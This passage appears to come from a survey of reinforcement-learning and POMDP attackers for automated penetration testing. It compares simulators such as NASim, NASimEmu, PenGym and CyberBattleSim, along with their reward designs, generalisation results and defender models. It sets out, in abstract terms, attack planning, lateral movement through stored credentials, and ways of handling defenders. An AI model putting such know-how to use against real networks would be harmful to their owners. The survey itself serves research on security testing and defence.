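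During an episode, only the compromised, reachable and discovered flags and the access level in each row can change. In the three-host network from earlier, a successful exploit marks the web server as compromised, gives the attacker ordinary access and makes the workstation reachable. Privilege escalation raises the access to administrator. A subnet scan from the web server then marks the workstation as discovered, and the attacker can begin attacking it. All four values record the attacker's progress, and nothing in the simulator reverses them. NASim therefore keeps two of Hoffmann's assumptions, that the network is static and that the attacker never loses a host.

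The defender consists only of firewall rules and a chance that an exploit fails. Simon and colleagues set the success probability of every exploit and escalation to 0.9, partly to allow for defensive counter-measures. They also give these actions a penalty of 3, against 1 for a scan, partly because of the higher risk of detection. But nothing in the simulated network can detect an attack, so the penalty for an action is the same whether or not it would set off an alarm. Schwartz's own network generator used success probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, based on a standard rating of the complexity of popular exploits. The thesis assigns the highest probability to the most complex attacks, which is presumably a mistake.

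NASim improves in one respect on the MDP that Hoffmann criticised. An exploit always fails if the host is not running the targeted service, and the success probability applies only when the service is running. Repeated attempts therefore cannot compromise a host without the flaw.

### Ninety-six actions and a reward of 91

The number of actions grows with the number of hosts and with the variety of software. With $H$ hosts, $O$ operating systems, $S$ services and $P$ processes, it is

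$$|A| = H\times\big(4+O\times(S+P)\big).$$

Simon and colleagues use at most eight hosts and two of everything else, which gives 8 × (4 + 2 × (2 + 2)) = 96 actions. In their set-up a sensitive host is worth 100. An attacker that makes no mistakes and has no bad luck scans it for its operating system and its services, exploits it, scans its processes and escalates its privileges, which earns

$$100-(1+1+3+1+3)=91.$$

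An episode ends when the attacker has administrator access to two sensitive hosts. Usually it must first take over an entry host, worth only 5, and scan for the others from there. Without errors, this takes 16 actions and gives a total of 5 + 100 + 100 − 27 − 1 = 177, plus small bonuses for discovering hosts.

### The first agents

Schwartz tested three versions of Q-learning on three networks, each with 16 hosts, five exploitable services and two sensitive hosts. Two versions store an estimate for each state and action in a table. One usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, and the other gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. The third, deep Q-learning, replaces the table with a neural network, which can make reasonable estimates for states it has not seen. Each agent trained for two minutes on a laptop. Each action subtracted 1 from the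 total reward and each sensitive host captured added 10. The attacker had to exploit at least three hosts, so the best possible total was 20 − 3 = 17.

All three trained agents found attacks that scored between 15 and 17. Deep Q-learning succeeded in all 30 test runs on every network, and the table-based agents succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent. On the easiest network, an agent that acted at random succeeded in 97 per cent of runs within the limit of 500 actions, which was better than one of the trained agents. But the random agent's best score there was −49, so training on that network mostly taught the agents to waste fewer actions. On the other two networks, the random agent succeeded in only 40 and 53 per cent of runs.

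If each service on a host can be present, absent or unknown to the agent, 16 hosts with five services each have $3^{80}$ combinations, or about $10^{38}$. The agents could still learn because they needed good estimates only near the path to the sensitive hosts, and because every episode used the same network. The table-based agents completed up to 265,000 episodes in their two minutes, while deep Q-learning completed about 4,000 and learned more from each. Schwartz also gave the agents every host's address and the connections between subnets in advance.

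On networks of up to 18 hosts, all three agents did at least as well as random choice. Beyond that, deep Q-learning and the table-based agent with bonuses declined quickly, while the simpler table-based agent held up until 33 hosts and did worse than random at 43. With 18 hosts and up to 51 exploits, deep Q-learning was hardly better than random. Schwartz partly blamed the two-minute limit, since a larger neural network is slower and completes fewer episodes in that time. Six years later, *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2024) still judged the training environments and sets of actions too small for such agents to carry out a complete penetration test.

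The lasting result was the simulator's speed. It ran between 17,000 and 126,000 actions a second on one core of the laptop, depending on the size of the network. By comparison, a simple scan between two virtual machines took a quarter of a second, and an exploit took three to five seconds.

### Taking notes

In 2025 Simon and colleagues removed the two advantages that Schwartz's agents had, an unchanging network and a map of it. Their StochNASim generates a new network of five to eight hosts for every episode, with new operating systems, services and processes. Each observation shows only what the latest action revealed, so if the agent scans one host's operating system and then another's, the second observation omits the first result. A zero in an observation can mean either that a service is absent or that the agent did not look for it.

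An agent in this position needs some form of memory, and Simon and colleagues compared five agents with different kinds. All five use PPO, the training method that changes the policy in small steps. The plain version has no memory. A second agent uses frame stacking, which means it receives its last few observations together. Two others use neural networks designed for sequences. An LSTM keeps a running summary of all past observations and learns what to include in it. Transformer-XL can access individual observations within a long window.

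The fifth agent takes notes. It receives the latest observation together with a second table that accumulates everything earlier observations revealed. The update takes the larger of the old and new value in each cell:

$$N_t=\max(N_{t-1},\,o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $N_t$ is the notes after it. Once a scan puts a 1 in a service's column, the 1 stays there for the rest of the episode. The agent sees the latest observation separately because otherwise an action that reveals nothing new would seem to have had no result.

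The comparison was careful by the standards of the field. For each agent, an automatic search tried different training settings in 250 trials of up to 5 million actions. Simon and colleagues then trained each agent five more times with its best settings, using different random numbers each time.

| Agent | Training actions until results levelled off | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 4 million | spreads its actions over all types and needs many more of them |
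| Frame stacking | 4 million | scans little, tries exploits in turn, but fits escalations to what it has learned |
| LSTM | 4 million | scans, yet takes almost twice as many actions as the best agents |
| Transformer-XL | 2 million | never scans and tries everything in turn |
| Notes | 1 million | scans first, then picks the matching exploit |

The note-taking agent also earned the most reward, but it was no faster than the frame-stacking and Transformer-XL agents. All three finished in 15 to 20 actions on average, even though the Transformer-XL agent tried every exploit on a host until one worked and then every privilege escalation.

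The numbers in the set-up explain how brute force can keep pace. There are four exploits for each host, and only one fits, since the host runs one of two operating systems and one of two services. An attacker that tries them in a fixed order needs 2.5 attempts on average, and another 2.5 for the escalation if it starts again from nothing. That makes five actions, exactly as many as the scan-first attack needs. But all five cost 3, so the host costs 15 instead of 9, and over three hosts the brute-force attacker earns about 18 less. (This ignores the one in ten attempts that fail by chance.)

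With a realistic number of exploits, the two attackers no longer tie. If one of 20 exploits worked, the brute-force attacker would need 10.5 attempts on average, while the scanning attacker would still need two scans and one exploit. Scanning would also be the better choice against a defender that reacted to failed exploits, as in the three-host network. In a simulator with four exploits per host and no defender, brute force is a reasonable strategy to learn.

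Simon and colleagues conclude that elaborate memory is unnecessary for this task, but this result may depend heavily on the simulator. Notes work because everything a scan reveals stays true until the episode ends. They acknowledge that if a host could shut down or an administrator could change a firewall rule, the notes would be wrong and the agent could not tell. The notes also omit whether past actions succeeded, so the agent cannot learn from a failed exploit as a POMDP attacker can by updating its belief. The largest network had only eight hosts. When the same group later added an LSTM to a note-taking agent on networks of up to 40 hosts, the agent solved a larger share of networks at almost every setting.

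### Four networks learned by heart

Simon and colleagues also measured how much the changing networks matter. They trained two versions of the note-taking agent, five times each, for a million actions. One version trained on the same four networks throughout, one for each size from five to eight hosts, while the other trained on a new network in every episode.

The agent trained on four networks reached an average reward of 195 on them but failed on 100 newly generated ones. The agent trained on changing networks earned 167 on both its training networks and new ones. It needed the full million actions, whereas training on four networks levelled off after 250,000.

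Scanning a given host in a fixed network always produces the same answer, so an agent can learn which exploit to use on that host and skip the scan. Skipping the nine scans of a typical episode adds 9 points, which probably accounts for some of the higher score. The list of moves the agent has learned for four networks is useless on a fifth. Training on a single fixed network can cause the same problem, so Schwartz's results show that Q-learning can find a good attack on a particular network but are little evidence of how it would do on any other. Four is a very small number of training networks, and the experiment does not show how many would have been enough.

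Even changing networks contain regularities that an agent can exploit. All the agents except the one with the LSTM did best on networks of seven hosts. NASim's generator puts one host in the entry subnet, one in the sensitive subnet and up to five in a subnet of ordinary users, so the seventh host is always the last in the user subnet, and the agents learned to target it. An eighth host makes the generator create another subnet, and every agent except plain PPO did worse. An agent can therefore overfit to the generator as well as to a network. The 100 test networks came from the same generator, so the 167 figure does not measure performance on networks generated differently.

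### NASimEmu: from the simulator to ten virtual machines

Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023), in *NASimEmu*, had already objected to the habit of training and testing on one network, and they wanted to know whether agents trained in NASim could attack real software. They combined a modified NASim with an emulator that accepts the same actions and returns the same kind of observation. The emulator consists of Linux and Windows virtual machines, a router that separates the subnets, and an attacking machine with Metasploit, a standard collection of exploits. A program translates each of the agent's actions into instructions for the attacking machine and turns the output into a table of hosts.

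Janisch and colleagues made the simulator harder to memorise by shuffling host and subnet numbers in every episode and mixing several types of network in training. They also stopped it from ending an episode when the last sensitive host falls, because a real attacker doesn't know how many there are. The agent therefore has to decide when to stop, a problem that the terminate action solved in the 2012 POMDP. One type of training network has no sensitive host, so the agent should leave early, but the agents could not learn to do this. Janisch and colleagues instead ended every episode after 20 actions.

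The first experiment compared two neural networks. One has a fixed place for each of up to 30 hosts, with separate weights for each place and 77,294 parameters in total. The other applies the same small function to every host, then combines the results by averaging and taking the maximum. It has 4,684 parameters and accepts any number of hosts. Both did equally well on the types of computer network they trained on, but the second did better on types with an additional subnet and different numbers of hosts. It applies what it learns about one host to all of them, whereas the first has to learn the same thing separately for each place.

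For the second experiment, Janisch and colleagues trained the shared-function agent in simulation and then tested it on ten virtual machines, including the router and the attacker, all running on one ordinary computer. The agent scanned the entry host and exploited a web application on it. From there it found four more hosts in two subnets. It took over a host in one subnet, found no sensitive data, and scanned a host in the other. That host ran a database service, as every sensitive host in the training networks does. The agent entered it, escalated its privileges and recovered the sensitive file. The log numbers the actions from 0 to 17.

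The attack succeeded, but on the real machines connections sometimes dropped and exploits sometimes failed for no apparent reason. Neither happens in the simulator, which assumes that an exploit works whenever the right service is present. One exploit failed twice before it worked and another failed once, so three of the six exploit attempts in the log failed. Hoffmann considered unreliable exploits uncommon enough to ignore, but an attacker that followed his apply-once rule would have given up on both. One run cannot establish a failure rate, but it is a reason to doubt that the rule is harmless.

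The agent recovered more or less by accident. It has no memory of its actions, and a failed exploit leaves its view of the network unchanged, so it tends to choose the same action again. This also makes it repeat useless actions, and seven of the 18 logged actions were process scans, which do nothing in this emulator.

Janisch and colleagues take the result as confirmation that the simulator is realistic, but one successful run is limited evidence for that. They had adapted the simulator to the emulator's requirements, and the emulated network was of a type that the agent had met in training. (An appendix names a different type, but the logged command agrees with the main text.) The agent therefore passed separate tests on new types of network and on real software, but no test combined the two. The simulator also leaves out a lot. Attackers cannot find and reuse passwords, the hosts' configurations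 are unrelated to one another within a network type, and a firewall blocks either all traffic between two subnets or none. There is no active defender, although a modeller can add a decoy host with a negative reward.

### PenGym: training on the machines themselves

*PenGym* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains the agent in a cyber range instead of transferring it there afterwards. It runs each scan and exploit on a network of virtual machines and converts the outcome into the state and observations that the agent takes as input. The modeller doesn't have to supply success probabilities, because the exploits actually succeed or fail.

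In their experiments, agents trained this way reached the goal in 7.72 steps on average. Agents trained in simulation also reached it, but took 11.95 steps, about 55 per cent more. The simulator's fixed success rates are a likely cause, since an agent that has learned to expect one failure in ten will plan badly if some exploits always work and others often fail.

In the largest later test, training on real machines took about 17,000 seconds, against 14,000 in NASim, a much smaller slowdown than Schwartz's measurements would lead one to expect. The small difference suggests that the learning computations took up most of the time and that the agent carried out relatively few real actions. However, PenGym's networks have at most 16 hosts, as do NASimEmu's, according to Simon and colleagues. Training on changing networks takes far more actions than training on a single fixed network, and every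 new network would need new virtual machines, so there is still reason to use a simulator.

### Varying one vulnerable host

Roboticists addressed the same problem earlier with domain randomisation. They vary a simulator's details, such as lighting and textures, so widely that the real world looks to the robot like one more variation. StochNASim similarly varies whole networks. *Mind the Gap* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to single hosts, in a version closer to real software.

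Their agent first trains on a virtual machine with one known flaw, using real scanning tools and exploits. It records its scan results, which become a small simulation of that host. A language model then writes variants of these records, for example with the vulnerable program running on another port or under another version of the operating system. Human experts check that the variants are plausible. Finally, the agent trains on the variants by meta-learning, which looks for a starting policy that a few rounds of further training can adapt to any of them.

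Zhou and colleagues did this for 20 flaws and tested each agent on three altered versions of its original host. With five variants per flaw, the agents broke into 92 per cent of the altered hosts. With three variants the rate was 83 per cent, and eight gave no improvement over five. Agents trained by plain PPO on the original host alone broke into 44 per cent, and the rate for April, an earlier method from the same group, was 14 per cent.

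All three methods did well on the original host. PPO and April failed after small changes that made the scan results look different, even though the flaw and the right exploit stayed the same. This is the same failure that StochNASim exposed, but here it occurred on a single machine.

The agents could also transfer some of what they had learned to a host with an entirely different flaw. They needed further training to attack it, but this took 2,429 seconds on average, compared with 4,045 from scratch. April was the next fastest, at 3,129 seconds.

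The 92 per cent needs some qualification because the agents trained for the kind of change they later faced. The variants and the test hosts differ from the original in the same respects, such as ports, services and operating system versions. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the variants from that of meta-learning. Each test involves one host, which leaves out subnets, firewalls and lateral movement. The flaws mostly let an attacker run programs on the host remotely. Zhou and colleagues add that they tested no decoy hosts.

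### Which networks to train on

Simon and colleagues returned to whole networks in 2026 with NASimJax, a rewrite of NASim that runs on graphics processors and trains agents up to 80 times faster. At its fastest it processes about 4 million actions a second. This speed let them train agents on networks of 16, 26 and 40 hosts for up to a billion actions. There are now three services and three processes, so the formula above gives 640 possible actions for 40 hosts.

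They compared plain domain randomisation, which generates a new random network after every episode, with methods that choose the training networks. Prioritized Level Replay stores the networks on which the agent seems to fall furthest short of what it could achieve, and trains the agent on them again. ACCEL also makes small changes to the stored networks, such as adding a service or moving a sensitive host. They trained each agent at one density, the probability that two subnets are connected, and tested it on unseen networks at five densities.

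The density of the training networks made little difference on 16 hosts. On 26 and 40 hosts, agents trained on sparse networks did best at every test density, including densities higher than any they had trained on. Many subnets in a sparse network are out of reach, so attacks are short and the agent can learn the basic steps before it meets longer attacks. Training on dense networks hurt every method, and domain randomisation most of all. When trained at the highest density for 26 hosts, domain randomisation solved an average of 29 per cent of the test networks, or 19 per cent with an LSTM. The methods that choose their training networks all stayed above 90 per cent with the LSTM.

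These methods still need some easy networks to start from. On 40-host networks at the highest density, ACCEL with an LSTM solved about 31 per cent of the test networks, while two forms of replay solved 72 and 55 per cent. ACCEL's small changes can make an easy network slightly harder, but they cannot produce easy networks when nearly all the generated ones are hard.

The rates for 40 hosts depend heavily on the training method. In a separate comparison at a middle density, with domain randomisation and no LSTM, PPO solved about 15 per cent and a newer form of Q-learning about 37 per cent. Simon and colleagues call neither a meaningful policy. Some of their choices make the task easier. The generator guarantees that every network has a solution, and during training the software rules out exploits that do not match a host's operating system and services. Unless this filter relies only on what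 the agent has already scanned, it gives the agent information it would otherwise have to scan for.

These are the newest transfer results for the NASim family, and they cover transfer between simulated networks. The training and test networks differed only in density, with the same number of hosts and share of vulnerable software. Simon and colleagues did not run their agents in NASimEmu or PenGym, and they leave open whether the policies would work there or against a defender. The largest emulated network on which a NASim-trained agent has attacked real software is therefore still far smaller than the 40-host simulated networks.

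## The information-decay model: a defender reduced to a rate of change

When a defender patches a host or closes a port, the information that an agent like StochNASim's has gathered becomes wrong, even if the defender never noticed the attacker. *POMDP + Information-Decay* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and El-Mahassni, 2020) presents a POMDP attacker that expects such changes. The attacker sees only the network, never the defender, so for its purposes the defender either analyses the network, which changes nothing, or alters it. The more often the defender alters the network, the sooner the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. A single number, the information decay factor $d$, expresses how fast this happens.

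Schwartz and colleagues avoided the fuller alternative, a partially observable stochastic game, because finding good policies for such games was still an open problem and the known simplifications need information about how the defender's actions work, which an attacker can hardly obtain. Earlier security games, such as Lye and Wing's 2005 game, included a defender but let both sides see the whole state.

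### How the decay factor works

The state is a list of properties, such as a host's operating system or whether a port is open. Each attacker action $a$ has an affected set $I(a)$, which contains the properties that the action changes or observes. Every property $S_j$ outside that set follows this rule:

$$T_d(s_j'\mid s_j,a)=\begin{cases}1-d & \text{if } s_j'=s_j\\[4pt] \dfrac{d}{|S_j|-1} & \text{if } s_j'\neq s_j\end{cases}$$

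Here $|S_j|$ is the number of values the property can take. After each attacker action, the defender changes each property outside the affected set with probability $d$, and the new value is equally likely to be any of the others. With $d=0.05$, each one changes once every 20 actions on average. The defender cannot change properties inside the affected set in the same step, so they depend only on the attacker's action. The belief update is the usual POMDP formula, with $T_d$ as the transition probability.

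Suppose a property has two possible values and the attacker has just observed one of them. After $k$ actions that don't involve the property, the attacker's belief that it still has that value is

$$b_k=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-2d)^k,$$

which starts at 1 and drifts towards 1/2. Without decay it would stay at 1 for ever. An attacker that then found a port closed after seeing it open would have no way to explain this, and the belief formula would divide by zero. Decay also weakens the conclusion from a failed exploit. The failure still shows that the flaw is absent now, but after enough steps another attempt may be worth its cost, so Hoffmann's apply-once rule no longer holds.

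### When to scan again

Suppose the attacker controls the web server on the three-host network, scans the workstation and finds system A. The defender then removes the attacker from the web server, and the attacker takes several actions to get back in. It now has to decide whether to trust the old scan.

If every action costs 1, as in the original example, a new scan is never worth it, since even an attacker with no idea which system is running does better by guessing. Suppose instead that a scan costs 1 and an exploit attempt costs 3, the penalties that Simon and colleagues used. Scanning again and then using the matching exploit costs 1 + 1.25 × 3 = 4.75 on average. The alternative is to try the exploit for A immediately and scan only if it fails. If the attacker's belief in A is $p$, that costs

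$$3+(1-0.8p)\times 4.75,$$

which is less than 4.75 only if $p$ is above 3/3.8, or about 0.79. (This ignores any further change during these last few actions.)

With $d=0.05$, the attacker's belief in A is 0.795 after five actions elsewhere and 0.766 after six. It should therefore trust the scan for up to five actions and repeat it after six. With $d=0.1$ the scan is too old after three actions, and with $d=0.01$ after 28.

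### An attacker that estimates the rate

A tester doesn't know how quickly a particular defender works, so Schwartz and colleagues also built an attacker that learns $d$ during the attack. They add $d$ to the hidden part of the state, and the attacker keeps a joint belief about the network and the defender's speed. Suppose it considers rates of 0.05 and 0.25 equally likely. It observes a property, takes one unrelated action, and checks the property again. If the value has changed, its belief in the faster defender rises from 1/2 to 0.25/0.30, or 5/6. If the value is the same, that belief falls only to 0.44, because one step without a change is weak evidence of a slow defender.

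The attacker considers only a limited set of rates. In steps of 0.1, this makes the state space ten times larger.

### Tests on one host and two machines

Schwartz and colleagues adapted two small problems from earlier work. The first, from the 2012 POMDP paper, has a single host with three possible operating systems and eight ports. Controlling the host earns a reward of 9,000, while each port scan or exploit subtracts 10 and each operating-system scan subtracts 50. The second is Lye and Wing's game on a network of two machines, where the attacker needs at least five actions to steal data worth 999 from a workstation. With the learned rate included, the models have 30,720 and 1,280 states, respectively.

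The researchers tested each attacker with no defender and against one that acted at random. On the two machines, they also tested it against a defender that planned with its own POMDP and could monitor the network with 90 per cent accuracy. They ran 1,000 simulated attacks of up to 100 steps for each pairing. They compared the decay attackers with the plain POMDP attacker ($d=0$) and, on the two machines, with an "oracle" that knew the planning defender's policy in advance and saw every defender's next move before it happened.

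With no defender, expecting decay did the attacker little harm. Every attacker with a fixed $d$ won all its attacks on the two machines, and the learning attacker earned slightly less reward because it repeated some actions. Against the random and planning defenders, both kinds of decay attacker earned significantly more than the plain one, and both won all their attacks against the planning defender. The oracle earned more than both decay attackers against the planning defender, as expected, but less against the random one, because it had planned for the wrong opponent and seeing each move in advance did not make up for that.

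The researchers picked the best $d$ for each defender after seeing the results, which makes the fixed-rate attacker look better than it should. The learning attacker did about as well without this advantage, so the improvement over the plain POMDP is probably real. The single-host problem also allows a rough check on whether $d$ matches the defender's actual rate of change. The random defender there has 20 actions, one of which closes any given open port, so that port closes with probability 0.05 per step. The best decay factor against this defender was also 0.05.

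Results were nearly constant for $d$ between 0.05 and 0.45 and then fell. Schwartz and colleagues attribute the fall to excessive caution, since the attacker kept repeating actions whose results it no longer trusted. At 0.7 and above, it sometimes cycled through the same few actions on the single host and never found the working exploit. The turning point is 0.5 because, by the formula for $b_k$, a single step at that value erases everything the attacker knows about a two-valued property. Above 0.5, the attacker believes that a port it has just seen open is now probably closed.

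### What a rate of change leaves out

The decay factor is the same after a quiet scan as after a noisy exploit. The attacker can learn that this defender is fast, but not that its own noise draws the defender to a host. It has no reason within the transition model to be stealthy, although a modeller can add penalties to the reward, as Sarraute and colleagues did with their detection cost. The model also cannot represent a defender who sees which exploit worked on the web server and patches the same flaw on the workstation, or one who learns over several attacks where the attacker usually goes next.

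Schwartz and colleagues argue that their attacker can still avoid honeypots, which are decoy hosts meant to attract intruders, if it has some chance of recognising them and the reward penalises entering one. This covers only decoys that were there from the start. A constant probability cannot represent a defender who notices the attacker and puts a decoy in its path.

The model makes two further simplifications that matter even if the defender ignores the attacker. First, all properties change independently and at the same rate, whereas reinstalling a host changes its software and removes the attacker's access at once. Second, the formula treats changes in every direction alike. The defender is supposed to undo the attacker's work, but if the formula is applied literally to the attacker's access, the attacker can gain control of a host it has never entered without doing anything. The researchers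 note that a modeller who knows more can replace the equal probabilities with others, which seems necessary for access.

### Ordinary users

Networks also change because people use them. *Analysis of automated adversary emulation techniques* (Applebaum, Miller and colleagues, 2017) models this with grey agents, simulated users on neither the red nor the blue side who open one set of connections per round on 11 to 21 hosts.

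Users matter to an attacker mainly because of their passwords. *Automated Adversary Emulation* (Miller, Alford and colleagues, 2021), written in 2018 at the US non-profit MITRE, explains that an attacker with administrator access to a Windows host can obtain the stored credentials of everyone who has logged in since its last restart. Logins therefore add credentials for the attacker to find, and a restart removes them. In the same team's 2016 model, a defender unaware of the attacker restarts machines and logs in at random.

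Miller and colleagues conclude that the attacker cannot plan the whole attack in advance, because it cannot even list the accounts it might discover. In their simulator, a global agent holds the true network. It checks whether each action is allowed, updates the network and tells the attacker only what the action revealed. The attacker then plans again from the beginning. It gives a plan of $n$ actions the score

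$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{R(a_i)}{i},$$

where $R(a_i)$ is the reward for the $i$-th action, so early rewards count most. It carries out only the first action of the best plan. This beat both a fixed sequence of steps and a greedy choice of the next action.

The team designed constant replanning for an unknown network, though it would seem to suit a changing one as well. In their formal model, facts stay the same unless the attacker changes them, and no action deletes a fact from the attacker's record, so the attacker would keep trying a password after its owner had changed it.

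### Hosts and connections that change

DynPen (Li and colleagues, 2024) trains an attacker by reinforcement learning while the hosts' attributes and the connections between them change. On its ten-node network, the attacker's actions are mostly exploits, and the model captures little of how one step of an attack makes the next possible. Wang and colleagues also object that DynPen does not quantify the changes. Without that measurement, it is hard to compare DynPen's network with a defender of a given $d$, or to know how much change its attacker can tolerate.

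*Defeating Network Dynamics*, a 2026 conference poster by Liu, Li and Wang, does state an amount of change. Its attacker looks for a path to industrial controllers on a simulated network of 50 nodes that go on and off line. With 20 per cent of the nodes unstable, it reached its target in more than 85 per cent of attacks, while a path-finding method that relies on a fixed map fell below 30 per cent. The poster also lists a detection rate of 85 per cent for the new attacker, far higher than for either method it beat, which is odd for a system meant to avoid alerts. It does not say how long a node stays off line.

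### AutoPT-Sim: generating networks that change

AutoPT-Sim, Wang and colleagues' own generator, represents a network as a graph whose nodes are devices and whose edges are connections. It uses one of three layouts: a simple tree, the "fat tree" that large data centres use, or a zoned layout, which is the most detailed. The zoned layout has an outer zone facing the internet, a general business area of several subnets, and a sensitive area that only the general area can reach. Its defences get stronger and valuable data more common towards the inside.

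Each host has an address, an operating system, services and other software with version numbers, stored accounts and a list of flaws. The generator draws on more than 500 known flaws and makes hosts on the same local network resemble one another, as machines in one department do. This improves on NASimEmu, where host configurations are unrelated. The exploits' success probabilities are less convincing. Wang and colleagues derive them from two public ratings, a flaw's severity and how likely attackers are to exploit it in the wild, but neither rating measures how often an attempt works against a vulnerable host.

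AutoPT-Sim models the attacker on the 14 phases of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of observed attacker behaviour, which run from reconnaissance to the final damage. It places one phase, the preparation of tools, before the test and condenses the others into 11 actions with preconditions, outcomes and durations. A single action can serve several phases. Exploiting a flaw, for instance, can provide initial access, higher privileges or movement to another host. A scan takes two time units and returns each software version with a probability of 50 per cent. Only two actions alter the network itself, one by making or breaking a connection and the other by forcing a host on or offline.

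The defender has nine actions, four of which alter the network. It can patch a randomly chosen flaw on a host, which also ends any access the attacker gained through that flaw. It can also cut a connection, change the stored credentials, or take a host offline for five time steps, after which the attacker has lost access to it.

Other changes are random, and a parameter, $p_{\text{change}}$, sets the proportion of the network they affect. The generator adds or modifies nodes, along with their connections and attributes, and saves the result as a series of snapshots. Wang and colleagues published networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 nodes. The researcher decides when to switch from one snapshot to the next, so $p_{\text{change}}$ sets how much changes but not how often. Because the snapshots exist before an attack begins, the researcher also has to decide what happens to the attacker's access when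 a host it controls differs in the next snapshot.

Wang and colleagues did not train an attacker on these networks, and they left the action data and the rules for computing the next state to a later release. The figure of 1,000 nodes is therefore the size of a dataset, not of a network on which anyone tested an attack.

### Change and detection together

Of the actual attack experiments covered here, *DYNAS* (Hassan, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest changing networks, with 83 to 86 hosts. Its simulator extends NASimEmu's. At the hardest setting, a service has a 1 per cent chance of temporarily disappearing, scans give wrong results 1.5 to 7 per cent of the time, and 1.5 per cent of actions time out. Each host also has a detection level that rises as the attacker acts. Above a threshold, the detection system isolates the host, patches it or monitors it more closely. The decay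 factor cannot represent this reaction to the attacker, but the defence still follows fixed rules and does not plan.

Hassan and colleagues trained four attackers both with all of these difficulties from the start and in three stages of increasing difficulty. The attackers had up to 400 actions per attack on a network where about 39 of the 83 hosts were valuable. Without stages, three of them captured only one or two valuable hosts on average. The fourth, in which one part of the policy sets a goal for several steps and another chooses the actions, captured 30. With stages, all four captured between 27 and 30. An untrained attacker that meets every defence at once collects so many penalties that it learns little, much as attackers trained only on dense networks did in NASimJax.

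The attackers can read each host's detection level and threshold exactly. Hassan and colleagues justify this on the grounds that authorised tests often grant such access, but a real intruder would have to guess. The difficulties are also either all present or all absent, so the results do not show how much harm the disappearing services do alone.

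## CyberBattleSim: from a scripted defender to a learning one

Microsoft released CyberBattleSim, a free simulator of attacks inside a company network, in April 2021. Unlike NASim, it includes a defender that can take machines back from the attacker, but only by following fixed rules. By 2023 other researchers had added decoys and defenders that learn. Their results are old and come from networks of about ten machines, so the scores matter less than the problems the researchers met when training both sides. Work from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about agents that can cope with networks they have not seen.

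### Nodes, planted flaws and stored credentials

The simulator represents a network as a graph. Each node has a value to the attacker, properties such as its operating system and software, and vulnerabilities that the scenario's author planted. Most nodes are machines, but a node can also be a storage account or a code repository. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) explains that the model starts after a break-in, so the attacker already owns one node and tries to take over others. The attacker sees only the parts of the network it has discovered.

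A vulnerability has a precondition, a success probability and an outcome. The precondition is a formula about the node's properties, for instance that it runs a certain operating system and lacks a certain update. The outcome may be ownership of the node or higher privileges on it. An outcome may also reveal properties of the node, other nodes, or credentials such as passwords and login tokens. The simulation runs no exploit code, which Microsoft presents as a safeguard because nobody can use an agent trained on such abstractions against a real network.

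The attacker has three types of action. In a local attack, it exploits a vulnerability on a node it owns, and in a remote attack, it exploits one on another node it has discovered. In a connection, it takes over a node by signing in. According to *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley, 2021), a connection succeeds if the attacker has discovered the target, picks a port with the right service and holds a matching credential.

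Microsoft illustrates the model with an attack across five machines. It breaks down into six actions:

| Action | Type | Change in the state |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit a file-sharing flaw on a Windows 8 machine | remote attack | attacker owns a second node |
| Search that machine for saved logins | local attack | attacker holds a credential for a Windows 7 machine |
| Sign in to the Windows 7 machine | connection | attacker owns a third node |
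| Exploit a flaw in a web server | remote attack | attacker owns a fourth node |
| Search the web server for saved logins | local attack | attacker holds a credential for a database |
| Sign in to the database | connection | attacker owns a fifth node |

The two searches don't take over anything, but the attack cannot continue without them. In Core Security's planner, an exploit needs only a controlled host that can reach the target. Lateral movement by credential also needs the credential, which may be stored elsewhere. If the database's password is on a laptop that doesn't connect onward to other machines, the attacker has to make a detour to the laptop, and the attack no longer follows the shortest path to the database. Microsoft found that learning agents have trouble with this because they usually have no memory for storing a credential and retrieving it later.

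The credentials are fixed because, unlike in MITRE's model, no ordinary users log in. The sample network ToyCTF (a toy version of a "capture the flag" hacking contest) also represents privilege escalation as Hoffmann suggested, by including a second copy of its website node for a more privileged user.

### From seven actions to 1,542

Each connection needs a source node, a target node, a port and a credential, so every discovery multiplies the choices. Shashkov, Hemberg and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial agent-learning for cybersecurity*, used a chain of six nodes with five local attacks, two remote attacks, eight kinds of connection and five credentials. If the attacker owns $k$ nodes, has discovered $n$ and holds $c$ credentials, the number of actions it can specify is

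$$|A|=5k+2kn+8knc.$$

At the start $k=n=1$ and $c=0$, which gives 7 actions. Finding one more node and one credential raises this to 25, and taking over that node raises it to 50. Once the attacker controls all six nodes and has all five credentials, there are 30 + 72 + 1,440 = 1,542 actions, the total that Shashkov and colleagues report. NASim has only 96 actions for eight hosts, partly because its attacker never chooses a source node or a credential.

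Nearly all of the 1,542 actions are useless. If each credential opens one node through one port, only 30 of the 1,440 connections can succeed, and those 30 are just five sign-ins, each possible from six sources. An untrained attacker therefore fails almost every time. On ToyCTF, an agent acting at random needed about 500 steps to do what the best attack does in about 20, and people playing for the first time needed about 50.

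The attacker's score depends heavily on how the simulator treats these failures. In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023) replaced each invalid action with a random valid one and compared three ways of rewarding the agent. They trained it with A2C, which uses one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate how good the situation is. With a penalty of 1 for each invalid action, the attacker scored 0 because it stopped trying connections and never left its first node. When it received the substituted action's reward, it scored 283, but it could not tell which of its choices had been valid. A reward of 0 for every invalid action worked best, with a score of 359.

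### A defender with fixed rules

The built-in defender in Microsoft's CyberBattleSim scans nodes at random and reimages the infected ones, wiping them and restoring a clean copy. The project's README, reproduced in the software catalogue entry Ecosyste.ms' *CyberBattleSim*, gives a sample set-up with ten nodes. Every five steps the defender checks two of them, and it detects an infection with probability 0.6. Each scan therefore catches an infected node with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the node stays infected for about 42 steps on average. In a 20-step attack, a node infected at the start goes undetected through all four scans with probability $0.88^4$, or 0.60.

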